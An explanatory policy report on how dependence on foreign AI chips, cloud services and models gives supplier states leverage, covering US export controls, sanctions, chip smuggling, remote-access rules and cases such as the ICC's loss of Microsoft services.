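# Strategic dependencies in international AI agreements: compute access, cloud continuity, model updates and coercive leverage

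## When does relying on a foreign AI supplier give that supplier power?

Most countries run artificial intelligence (AI) on chips, cloud services and models that foreign firms supply under foreign law. Governments and companies sign agreements that settle how many chips a country may buy, who operates its data centres, which models its ministries may use and where its data may travel. A country has a strategic dependency when someone abroad can stop such a supply and the loss would do serious harm and be slow to repair. It is then a dependent country, and the state whose law governs its suppliers is the supplier state. Economists and political scientists studied how trade creates power long before today's AI existed. They focused mostly on goods, oil and bank transfers, but their distinctions still largely apply.

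### One hospital and its suppliers

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital's emergency department uses AI to sort chest X-rays so that a radiologist sees the most urgent ones first. A local software company sold the hospital the application, which sends each image to a model that a foreign developer trained and that runs on a foreign cloud provider's machines.

Several parties can stop this service. The software company can go bankrupt. The developer can close the account or retire the model, and the cloud provider can suspend its customers. A government with jurisdiction over the developer or the cloud provider can order that company to stop, and the two companies may be under different governments. If the data centre is in a third country, the authorities there can close it. A criminal can lock the software and demand a ransom, and an enemy can bomb the site. The chipmaker cannot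 stop tonight's scans, but it can refuse to supply the chips that the data centre will need next year.

These parties work at different layers of the AI stack, which is everything an AI service needs to run. Six layers are enough to describe the hospital's case: chips, data centres, cloud software, models, applications, and the upkeep of these five. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the stack more finely, into 14 layers and 137 elements. The six layers differ mostly in how fast a cut-off, meaning the stopping or degrading of a supply, affects the patient.

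| Layer | What the X-ray service needs from it | Effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors to run the model | Installed chips normally keep working; growth and replacement stop |
| Data centre | Building, power, cooling, network link | Immediate |
| Cloud software | Accounts, storage, security | Immediate if the provider operates it |
| Model | The system that reads the image | Immediate if the supplier runs the model; none at first if the hospital holds a copy |
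| Application | The radiologist's screen, the link to patient records | Immediate if it runs remotely |
| Upkeep | Security fixes, spare parts, new model versions | Little at first; faults build up over months |

A foreign supplier's power over the users of its AI model depends largely on who holds the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A hosted model runs on the supplier's machines and customers reach it over a network, so they lose access when the connection closes. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so a hospital that has downloaded them keeps its copy, but it still needs enough computing power to run the model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion weights. Even at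 half a byte each, the weights alone take up 1,400 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of about eighteen of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. A hospital that uses an open-weight model to avoid relying on a foreign developer may end up relying on a foreign chipmaker or cloud provider instead.

A government may have some leverage over a supplier with a head office or factory in its territory, but neither proves that it controls the supplier. The two can also be in different countries. Liu and Turobov link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but find only one position on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, they find one position linked to companies headquartered there and four located in the country.

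### The laws that can stop a supply

A supplier state can order its firms to stop supplying a foreign customer mainly through export controls and sanctions. An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send a listed technology to a foreign country or person. The government can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it. A sanction names a person, company or institution with which the state's own firms must stop doing business.

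*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes the American version. The Treasury Department imposes sanctions, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Commerce Department runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act, and can define them by destination, use or the user's nationality. An export control could therefore reach the hospital even if no official had heard of it, whereas a sanction would reach it only if an official had listed the hospital or someone it deals with.

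Compelled disclosure means that a legal order requires a provider to hand over data it holds, while the service keeps running. Under the American CLOUD Act, this includes data the provider holds abroad.

Woodward and Rogoyski trace how American export controls have expanded over four years. The October 2022 controls covered chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. A January 2025 rule extended controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the next administration rescinded it before its main obligations took effect. In June 2026, controls were extended to access to two running models, which their developer, Anthropic, switched off for everyone. China also has export controls and could use them to withhold future generations of its firms' models.

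### From trade to coercion

A hospital that buys an AI service from abroad is engaged in ordinary trade as long as it could change supplier within days at little cost. If it could not, it is dependent on the supplier. Leverage is the ability to obtain a concession because the other side fears losing the supply. Coercion is the use of that leverage to make a demand, with a threat to cut off the supply if the demand is refused.

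Relying on a foreign AI supplier does not automatically give that supplier power. A developer that retires an old model may cripple a hospital's service without wanting anything from the hospital. A state gets little leverage from its firms' sales if it has no legal means of stopping them. But the prospect of a cut-off can give a state leverage even if the cut-off never happens. Chavez recounts that in February 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. The next day, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure.

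Dependency is not a mistake in itself. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) argue that self-sufficiency is impossible for most countries and that going without the best systems also threatens a state's freedom of action. The hospital presumably bought the foreign model because it read X-rays better than any domestic alternative.

*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of trade as a source of power. Hirschman argued that because a state can interrupt its own trade, it has influence over any partner that would find the interruption hard to bear. How much influence depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how long and painful the adjustment would be. A small country's hospitals, for example, might account for a thousandth of a cloud provider's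 sales but rely on it for all their cloud computing. Hirschman also argued that trade can give a supplier influence without any threat, because groups in the partner country come to depend on the trade and press their government to stay on good terms with the supplier. A local software company that relies on a foreign AI supplier would be one such group.

David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton have since tested Hirschman's predictions. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. In AI, the United States has the advantage, so a country's overall influence through trade is a poor guide to its power over a single input.

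Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) distinguishes sensitivity, the immediate cost of a change before anyone has adjusted to it, from vulnerability, the cost that remains after adjusting. Suppose two hospitals each lose €20,000 a day in overtime and delays when the X-ray service stops. One has a second model under contract and, after switching to it, pays €1,000 a day more than before. The other finds no substitute, hires extra radiologists and is still €15,000 a day worse off. The hospitals are equally sensitive, but the second is fifteen times as vulnerable, so a supplier would have more leverage by threatening it.

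Adjustment also takes time. Suppose an older model on the hospital's own computers can do the work for 20 days (the cover time), but installing and checking a new supplier's system takes 90 days (the replacement time). The hospital then has no service for 70 days. A threat to cut off service is strongest when this gap is long, but whether it succeeds also depends on what the supplier state would lose and what it demands.

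### Denying access and watching traffic

Hirschman's argument was about pairs of countries. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) applies it to networks. Banks join the payment system that other banks already use. A provider with more traffic learns more and can work more cheaply, which brings it more traffic. A few hubs end up carrying most of what flows through the network, without anyone planning it. Most of these hubs are in rich economies, above all the United States.

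A state with authority over a hub can deny others the use of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. To do either, the state needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can compel the hub's operators to act. In 2019, Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could do both in financial messaging, the system banks use to send each other instructions. They judged that the United States could also collect information from the internet, but had no institution with the power to demand that other states be disconnected.

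For AI, it has the legal means to do both. Chavez's kill switch (sanctions and export controls) and long arm (compelled disclosure and surveillance) correspond closely to the two effects, and a defence against one may be useless against the other. If the hospital encrypts its stored scans and keeps the key, a disclosure order to the cloud provider yields only scrambled files, but the encryption does not keep the service running. It also protects the scans less while the model is processing them, because the model generally needs a readable image.

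The theory fits AI imperfectly because, as Woodward and Rogoyski observe, the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure behind them rather than a network. That probably affects how long the supplier's power lasts. A bank that leaves the common messaging system loses its link to all the other banks, whereas a hospital can change models without persuading any other hospital to do the same. Concentration in AI seems to rest more on the cost of building the systems than on users' need to be on the same system as other users. Keohane and Nye expected lopsided networks to even out as gaps filled, while Farrell and Newman expected the hubs to become entrenched.

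### Firms, states and attackers

If a hospital's radiology AI stops working, the company that supplies it may have chosen to cut off access, that company's government may have ordered it to, or an outsider may have attacked the system. The hospital may not be able to tell which. Chavez wants the US government to name the legal authority behind every cut-off, partly so that nobody can present a government order as a provider enforcing its own rules.

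Firms can restrict a foreign customer's access without a government order, as SpaceX did when it limited Ukraine's use of Starlink, its satellite internet service. A firm may also stop providing a service because it has run out of money. Woodward and Rogoyski take this risk seriously because investment in the leading AI developers has far exceeded their earnings. But firms have good reasons to keep some control, including the ability to close the accounts of customers who misuse their systems. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations.

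A contract can restrain a provider's own choices but not its government's, because a sanctions order overrides whatever the provider has promised. Only that government can agree to limit its power to issue such orders.

An attacker needs no relationship with the hospital or its suppliers, and can cut off service even when the supplier is loyal, for example by destroying its only data centre for the region. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) gives Iran's targeting of data centres with drones as an example of direct attack. Ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until it pays, has already halted health services, and a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency in 2022.

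### Where the computing power and the models are

Song and colleagues put the United States and China together at more than 90 per cent of global AI data-centre capacity. The figure traces back to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips) and China had 15 per cent. Those shares add up to about 90 per cent, and they come from a dataset that covered an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total.

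A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, dated 27 October 2026, uses customs records to trace chips. It puts 72 per cent of the AI compute (computing power) acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else, nearly twice what the older figures implied. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same release, gives the American share for the first half of 2026 as 78 per cent. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many are weaker models. Because the two Epoch estimates measure different things, the drop from 15 to 10 per cent does not show that China's share fell. The Chinese figure is also less certain than the American one. Epoch's median estimate in April 2026 was that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute.

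Counting compute by location understates American reach, because American firms also own machines abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Farrell and Newman would expect this increase, though two years is a short period. One important hub lies outside both leading states. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

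Models are even more concentrated. Poleg charted Epoch's database of notable models up to August 2026 and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train them. The database includes only selected models, and training compute is only a rough measure of quality, but Woodward and Rogoyski also say that a small number of firms in two countries have the most capable models.

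The United States and China have different kinds of leverage. Customers mostly use the leading American models, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, as hosted services, which an order from Washington can stop today. Several prominent Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's R1, are open-weight. Beijing could withhold the next version, but it could not recall the copies that foreign users already run on their own machines. It could still cut off access for a hospital that used one of these models through a Chinese cloud provider.

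## How can control over AI chips be used as leverage?

A government that controls exports of AI chips mostly has power over what another country will be able to run next year. Suppose the hospital's health ministry wants to stop renting foreign computing power and orders 1,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for its own data centre. If the sale needs an American licence, the US government can pressure the ministry at several points, including some after the chips arrive.

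### What a licence lets a government do

The simplest step is for a government to refuse an export licence, but it can also delay its decision. A delay hurts a ministry that is already paying for a finished building, and the ministry may never learn whether the delay was deliberate.

If the government does grant a licence, it can cap the quantity and attach conditions, as the United States does for sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, used to presume that it would deny such sales. In January 2026, it began to judge them case by case under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The seller must give American customers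 priority, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Washington also put a 25 per cent tariff on these chips, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

Those conditions mostly concern security and domestic supply, but a government could ask for other things. 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes rules the Trump administration was considering in March 2026, under which countries that wanted more than 200,000 chips might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. A demand for investment fits the definition of leverage more closely than a demand to screen customers.

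A government can also revoke a licence or change the rules before delivery. BIS can change its rules quickly because the Export Control Reform Act lets it do so without prior notice or public comment. BIS can also hold a restriction in reserve. In September 2025 it extended its controls to affiliates of the foreign companies on its restricted lists, and two months later it suspended the measure for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Companies that the measure would affect have to plan for its return.

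Once the chips are running, the supplier state can still interfere with their upkeep. A replacement for a failed chip is a new export and may need a new licence. The state can also apply pressure through software. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified its controls on certain software keys, the codes that unlock a program for use. If the ministry's data-centre software needed a new key every year, a refusal could disrupt the service within months, even though the chips still worked.

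China could use its own export controls in the same way against buyers of Chinese chips. For now it has little to withhold, because it is short of AI chips itself (Morales, 2026, *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia*).

### How American law covers chips made abroad

The ministry's chips might never enter the United States. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and even the Blackwell chips it makes in Arizona went back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory (James, 2026, *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*).

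American export law covers many AI chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to a foreign-made product if certain American technology or software was used directly to produce it, or if the essential equipment in the factory that made it was itself produced that way. Practically every factory that can make leading AI chips uses American equipment, so the rule covers almost all such chips, including those designed by companies outside the United States. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 extension of this jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods. The rule now applies to advanced computing chips wherever they are being sent.

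For the same reason, a country has limited chances of escaping this dependence by designing its own chips. BIS requires chip factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 it removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. A start-up in such a country may therefore depend on a US government decision to get its own design manufactured.

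### New deliveries and installed chips

If deliveries stop, the ministry's installed chips do the same work as before, but its country's share of the world's AI compute shrinks as the world total grows. Suppose that share is *s* on the day of the last delivery and the world total grows by a factor *g* each year. If none of the country's chips fail, its share after *t* years is *s*/*g*ᵗ. The table starts from a share of 2 per cent and uses two assumed growth rates.

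| Time since the last delivery | Share if the world total doubles each year | Share if it triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| 6 months | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 1 year | 1% | 0.7% |
| 2 years | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 years | 0.25% | 0.07% |

In the doubling case, a six-month delay reduces the country's share by almost a third, though a large delivery later could make up the loss. A real country would do somewhat worse than the table shows, because chips wear out. If a fifth of the original stock failed each year, three-fifths would be left after two years.

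A smaller share would affect some users more than others. The hospital needs a fixed amount of computing to read its X-rays, so it would notice nothing until chips began to fail. A company that trains models in competition with foreign rivals would suffer within a year, as would a country whose use of AI was growing quickly. An operator with a half-built data centre would be worse off still, because it has to pay for the building and the power connection whether or not the chips arrive.

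Control over chips therefore gives useful leverage in a negotiation about the next five years, but little in a dispute that lasts weeks. For the same reason, a promise of future deliveries, such as the one the United States has given the United Arab Emirates, matters most to a country that is still building its computing capacity.

### From country quotas to remote access

The Biden administration's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious American attempt to manage the world's supply of chips, but it was never enforced. Published in January 2025, in the administration's last days, it sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies were in the first tier and faced few limits. The third tier consisted of China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau. Every other country was in the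 second tier and had a quota, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its country's quota by giving Washington certain assurances.

Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the rule's aim as keeping the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier. The rule classified buyers by their parent company's nationality as well as their own location. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker that the rule would have treated as Chinese because the Chinese firm Geely owns most of it.

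Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Its later regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally removed most of the rule and set up a different kind of control, effective 19 November 2026.

Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could rent one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A customer in Shanghai could therefore use a chip in Malaysia without a licence, provided that no Chinese company owned the chip. A separate requirement, in place since November 2023, already covered sales to companies with a Chinese parent anywhere in the world (Holland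 & Knight, 2026). The legal status of past rentals may be less clear, because the new rule makes assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, but China is the one that matters commercially. BIS will consider licence applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

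"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. According to the hardware vendor FiberMall, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips performs 180,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is 2,500 trillion per chip, and 2,500 times 16 gives a TPP of 40,000. The threshold therefore equals about 300 Blackwell chips, or slightly more than four racks. It equals about 760 H100s, the leading chip of 2023. Because BIS set the threshold in units of performance, it will take fewer chips to reach it as chips improve.

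Three hundred chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level that Harithas associates with GPT-4, a 2023 model, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶, which the Diffusion Rule treated as the frontier. The control therefore covers many data centres that could not train a leading model in any useful time, although they could run one for customers. The Diffusion Rule had been less strict about small purchases outside the embargoed countries. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, it let an eligible buyer import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year under an exception for amounts that posed no significant security risk.

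Splitting the chips between sites does not avoid the control because, as Morrison Foerster explain, BIS counts data centres that share work and data as a single system. Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid it either. American export law often exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content, but that exemption does not apply here. The restriction also still applies after the chips are sold. If an operator buys chips for local customers, even second-hand, and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use.

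For dependent countries, the most important provision may be the one on existing data centres. An operator that was already selling significant computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it carries on without one, it will "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily remove chips from a data centre in Johor, but it can refuse the operator's next order. This gives it leverage over how operators use the chips they already have, though much less over an operator that never intends to buy more.

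### Do the new licences favour American operators?

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Chips destined for a company that is headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. BIS says chips sold to these five countries are at higher-than-normal risk of being diverted to users whom American law bars. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting colleagues.

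If the health ministry is Malaysian, it now needs a licence for its 1,000 chips, but Microsoft or Amazon could receive the same chips for a nearby data centre without one. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes this as a two-tier market, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and an exemption for the big American cloud companies.

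This almost certainly pushes customers towards American operators, who can promise capacity with more confidence than a competitor waiting for a licence. The strength of the push depends on how many licences BIS grants and how quickly. Singapore's government has said it is discussing "trusted access" for its companies with American officials. If BIS approved most applications within weeks, the advantage would be small. The push also depends on sellers, who may respond to a licence requirement by stopping deliveries even if officials reject no applications. Nvidia had ended shipments to Southeast Asia by 8 December, less than three weeks after the rule took effect, according to Morales.

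It is less clear whether Washington intended to favour its own firms. The exclusion can be defended on security grounds, because American courts can reach an American parent company, which has a lot to lose by breaking the rules. But *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also mentions a commitment to promoting the global adoption of American technology. An American head office is also an imperfect sign of a trustworthy supply chain. Super Micro, an American server maker, is part of a Singaporean investigation into possible false declarations about servers, and American authorities are also looking into it.

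The exclusion changes the kind of dependency the ministry has. Chips it owned would keep working for years after a cut-off. If it rents from an American cloud company instead, an order from Washington could stop its service the same day, even though the machines are in Malaysia.

The rule puts pressure on governments as well as buyers. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system. Import restrictions would hurt exporters outside the AI industry. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (Park Ji-eun, 2026), a Korean news report, quotes Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, who expects the rule to weaken demand for AI computing across the region. Malaysia, which has a trade agreement with the United States, was already considering a law to supervise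 its data centres.

### The evidence that chips reach barred users

The United States justifies these controls by arguing that Chinese companies, and perhaps the Chinese military, end up using chips sold to friendly countries. BIS wants to prevent uses including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. There is strong evidence that Chinese companies have used restricted chips, although some did so legally.

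Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia. Garekar points out that renting computing power from such data centres to Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent was not in itself illegal before the November rule. Smuggling is a separate allegation. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Singapore and the United States are both investigating.

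Morales (2026), in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*, reports that prosecutors in Taiwan have brought indictments over 64 servers with recent Nvidia chips. Authorities stopped 56 of them because of problems with the paperwork, and eight got through. In total, 74 servers reached China, worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Estimates of the whole trade are much larger. *No Red Flags*, written by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about 900,000 chips if all of them were Blackwells in racks that draw 120 kilowatts each. The real mix is surely different, so this only indicates the scale. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute. Both estimates are less certain than a customs seizure, but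 both would have to be very wrong for the problem to be minor.

Chatham House accepts that smuggling is widespread but draws a different conclusion from it, that chip controls will largely fail to hold China back. It argues that Chinese developers are getting more out of less hardware, citing DeepSeek's models as an example. That may be right about China, which has its own chipmakers and some of the world's best AI engineers. It is much less reassuring for the Malaysian ministry, which has neither. Chip controls can fail against China and still give the supplier state a great deal of leverage over third countries such as Malaysia.

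Singapore says it does not condone companies that use their links with the country to get around other states' laws. Its home affairs ministry has also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations, despite repeated requests. Better cooperation between investigators would address diversion without requiring every hospital and university in the country to get a licence.

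### Locating or disabling a chip from a distance

Another way to target smuggling more narrowly would be to check where each chip is. A computer at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a key that only it holds. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because ordinary network faults can also cause delays.

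The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. It was still a bill in Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House. The November rule relies mainly on paperwork, requiring sellers and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had developed optional, customer-installed monitoring software that could show where customers' chips were.

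In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over an alleged security risk in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator asked about reports that such chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained a kill switch or a back door.

In Farrell and Newman's terms, a location check gives information to the supplier state, whereas a disabling feature would let that state deny access. A disabling feature would remove most of the protection of owning the hardware. If a chip worked only while it held a permit that the supplier renewed every 30 days, the ministry's cover time would shrink from years to at most 30 days, and its own data centre would be nearly as exposed as a rented one. The feature would also create a security risk for the supplier state. Nvidia has argued against building in such a switch partly because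 hackers could find and use it, and that flaw would threaten American data centres along with everyone else's.

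## What happens when a cloud provider is told to stop serving a country?

A halt in chip sales hurts a country slowly, but a cloud provider can lock out a customer within minutes by changing a setting. Some of the damage takes months to appear, though, in systems that at first seemed to keep working.

### From the order to the last failure

Suppose the US Treasury sanctions the health ministry that owns the hospital. The ministry keeps its email, patient records and X-ray service on an American company's cloud. The order names the ministry but not its accounts, so the provider's lawyers must first work out which customers it covers. The Treasury also treats an organisation as sanctioned if sanctioned parties own at least half of it, so the order probably covers the hospital too. The lawyers have good reason to read the order broadly. Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) warns that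 an American company that serves a sanctioned person risks severe civil and criminal penalties.

The Treasury can soften an order with a general licence, which gives companies a limited time to end their dealings. *General License No. 12* (2026), issued by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, allowed 30 days for dealings with certain people whom OFAC had sanctioned on 18 August 2026. Chavez notes that Washington also let American users of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus program, receive updates for a time after a ban. These measures were discretionary, so the ministry could not count on similar relief. Without a licence, the provider normally has to stop at once.

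When the provider suspends the ministry's account, the ministry loses everything hosted there, including the X-ray service. It may also lose software hosted elsewhere, because many organisations have their cloud provider check staff identities for every program they use. The hospital's rota may run on a local company's servers, but nurses cannot open it if the American provider has to confirm who they are. Staff who have already logged in keep access until their access token, a temporary digital pass, expires. Microsoft's tokens last 60 to 90 minutes by default, so it could take an hour and a half for everyone to lose access.

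The later failures affect whatever is still running, such as servers in the hospital's basement that use the provider's software. These servers need certificates, small files that prove a server's identity to other computers. Since March 2026, industry rules have limited the life of public certificates to 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029. If the hospital has 40 certificates with evenly spaced expiry dates, the first will expire within five days of the cut-off and half within 100 days. Under the 2029 limit, half will expire within 24 days. A hospital that controls its own web addresses and servers can quickly get new certificates from another issuer, but a hospital that left all of this to its cloud provider may not be able to.

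Some software also has to connect to its maker's servers regularly. The standard version of Azure Local, which runs Microsoft's cloud software on a customer's own machines, must do so at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing programs keep running but the customer cannot create new virtual machines. Losing security fixes would cause problems more slowly. Microsoft publishes fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, so the hospital would miss its first set within five weeks. Its software would still work, but attackers could study the published fixes to find flaws that remained in it.

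The hospital would also have to retrieve its data. If it has 500 terabytes of old scans in the cloud and a connection of one gigabit per second, copying them takes at least 46 days. A 30-day licence would be too short, and without a licence the hospital could not start copying. Once it had the scans, it would still need software that can read the files and link them to patients.

| Time after the cut-off | What fails | What would help |
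|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Hosted email, records and AI models | A second provider already under contract |
| Up to 90 minutes | Logins to other companies' software | A separate identity service |
| Days to months | Certificates, one after another | Another issuer |
| About a month | Some locally run cloud software; first missed security fixes | Software built to run disconnected |
| Months | Defences against new attacks; access to data that nobody copied in time | Regular copies outside the provider's control |

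### The International Criminal Court

The best-documented case began in February 2025, when the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court's judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan. heise online's *Criminal Court* relays an Associated Press report from that May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

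Microsoft has given changing accounts of who disconnected Khan. Microsoft (2025) said on 28 May that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection, and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. On 10 February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further and told a committee of the UK Parliament that the decision was the ICC's and not Microsoft's (Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). According to Chavez, Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that the company had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose its service entirely.

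The May statement could still be literally true, since the court as a whole kept its service. But if the reporting is right, the court had little choice. A provider can enforce a sanction by telling the customer what will happen if it refuses to comply, without changing any account itself.

The court then prepared for more US sanctions. In 2025 it decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source German alternative, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. On 25 September 2026, Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the court had stopped using Microsoft, found emergency solutions for banking and health insurance, and paid staff months in advance.

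Two weeks later, on 9 October, the United States sanctioned the court itself. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reports that the sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies and financial services, and give American businesses six months to end their dealings with it. The court seems to have needed about a year to change its office software, so if it had waited for the order to start, it would have had only about half the time it needed.

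Office software was probably easier for the court to replace than the systems that hold its digital evidence. A prosecutor can change email provider in an afternoon, but a court that moves evidence has to show that nobody has altered it. *Life under sanctions* describes the court as significantly dependent on American IT companies for its daily work, and Opinio Juris had already raised concerns about the court's digital evidence in early 2025.

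Buying from a European company may not have protected the court either. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, says that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court because it feared American sanctions. This is a single report from a country with an interest in the story, but the fear is plausible, because the sanctions can reach foreign companies that help a sanctioned party. Even a small Dutch provider may need American banks, software or customers.

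The European Union's Blocking Statute can forbid European companies from complying with another state's sanctions. Quell reports that the Dutch foreign minister has called it the "nuclear option". *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urged the European Commission in November to activate it before the wind-down licence expires. Activation would give ProcoliX a legal duty to weigh against its fear of Washington. It could not make an American parent company break American law, and a European subsidiary of such a company would face contradictory legal demands.

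### Cut-offs without an American order

Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries, lost its Microsoft services because of EU sanctions. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of Nayara, and the EU put Nayara on its sanctions list on 18 July 2025. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned it. On 22 July, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and its access to Teams. Nayara said that it had also lost access to its own data.

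Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. It argued that it had paid for its licences and that Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of the EU sanctions. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, about eight days after suspending them, and said it was in talks with the EU about continuing them. It is not clear whether Microsoft restored them because of the lawsuit, those talks or a reassessment of the law.

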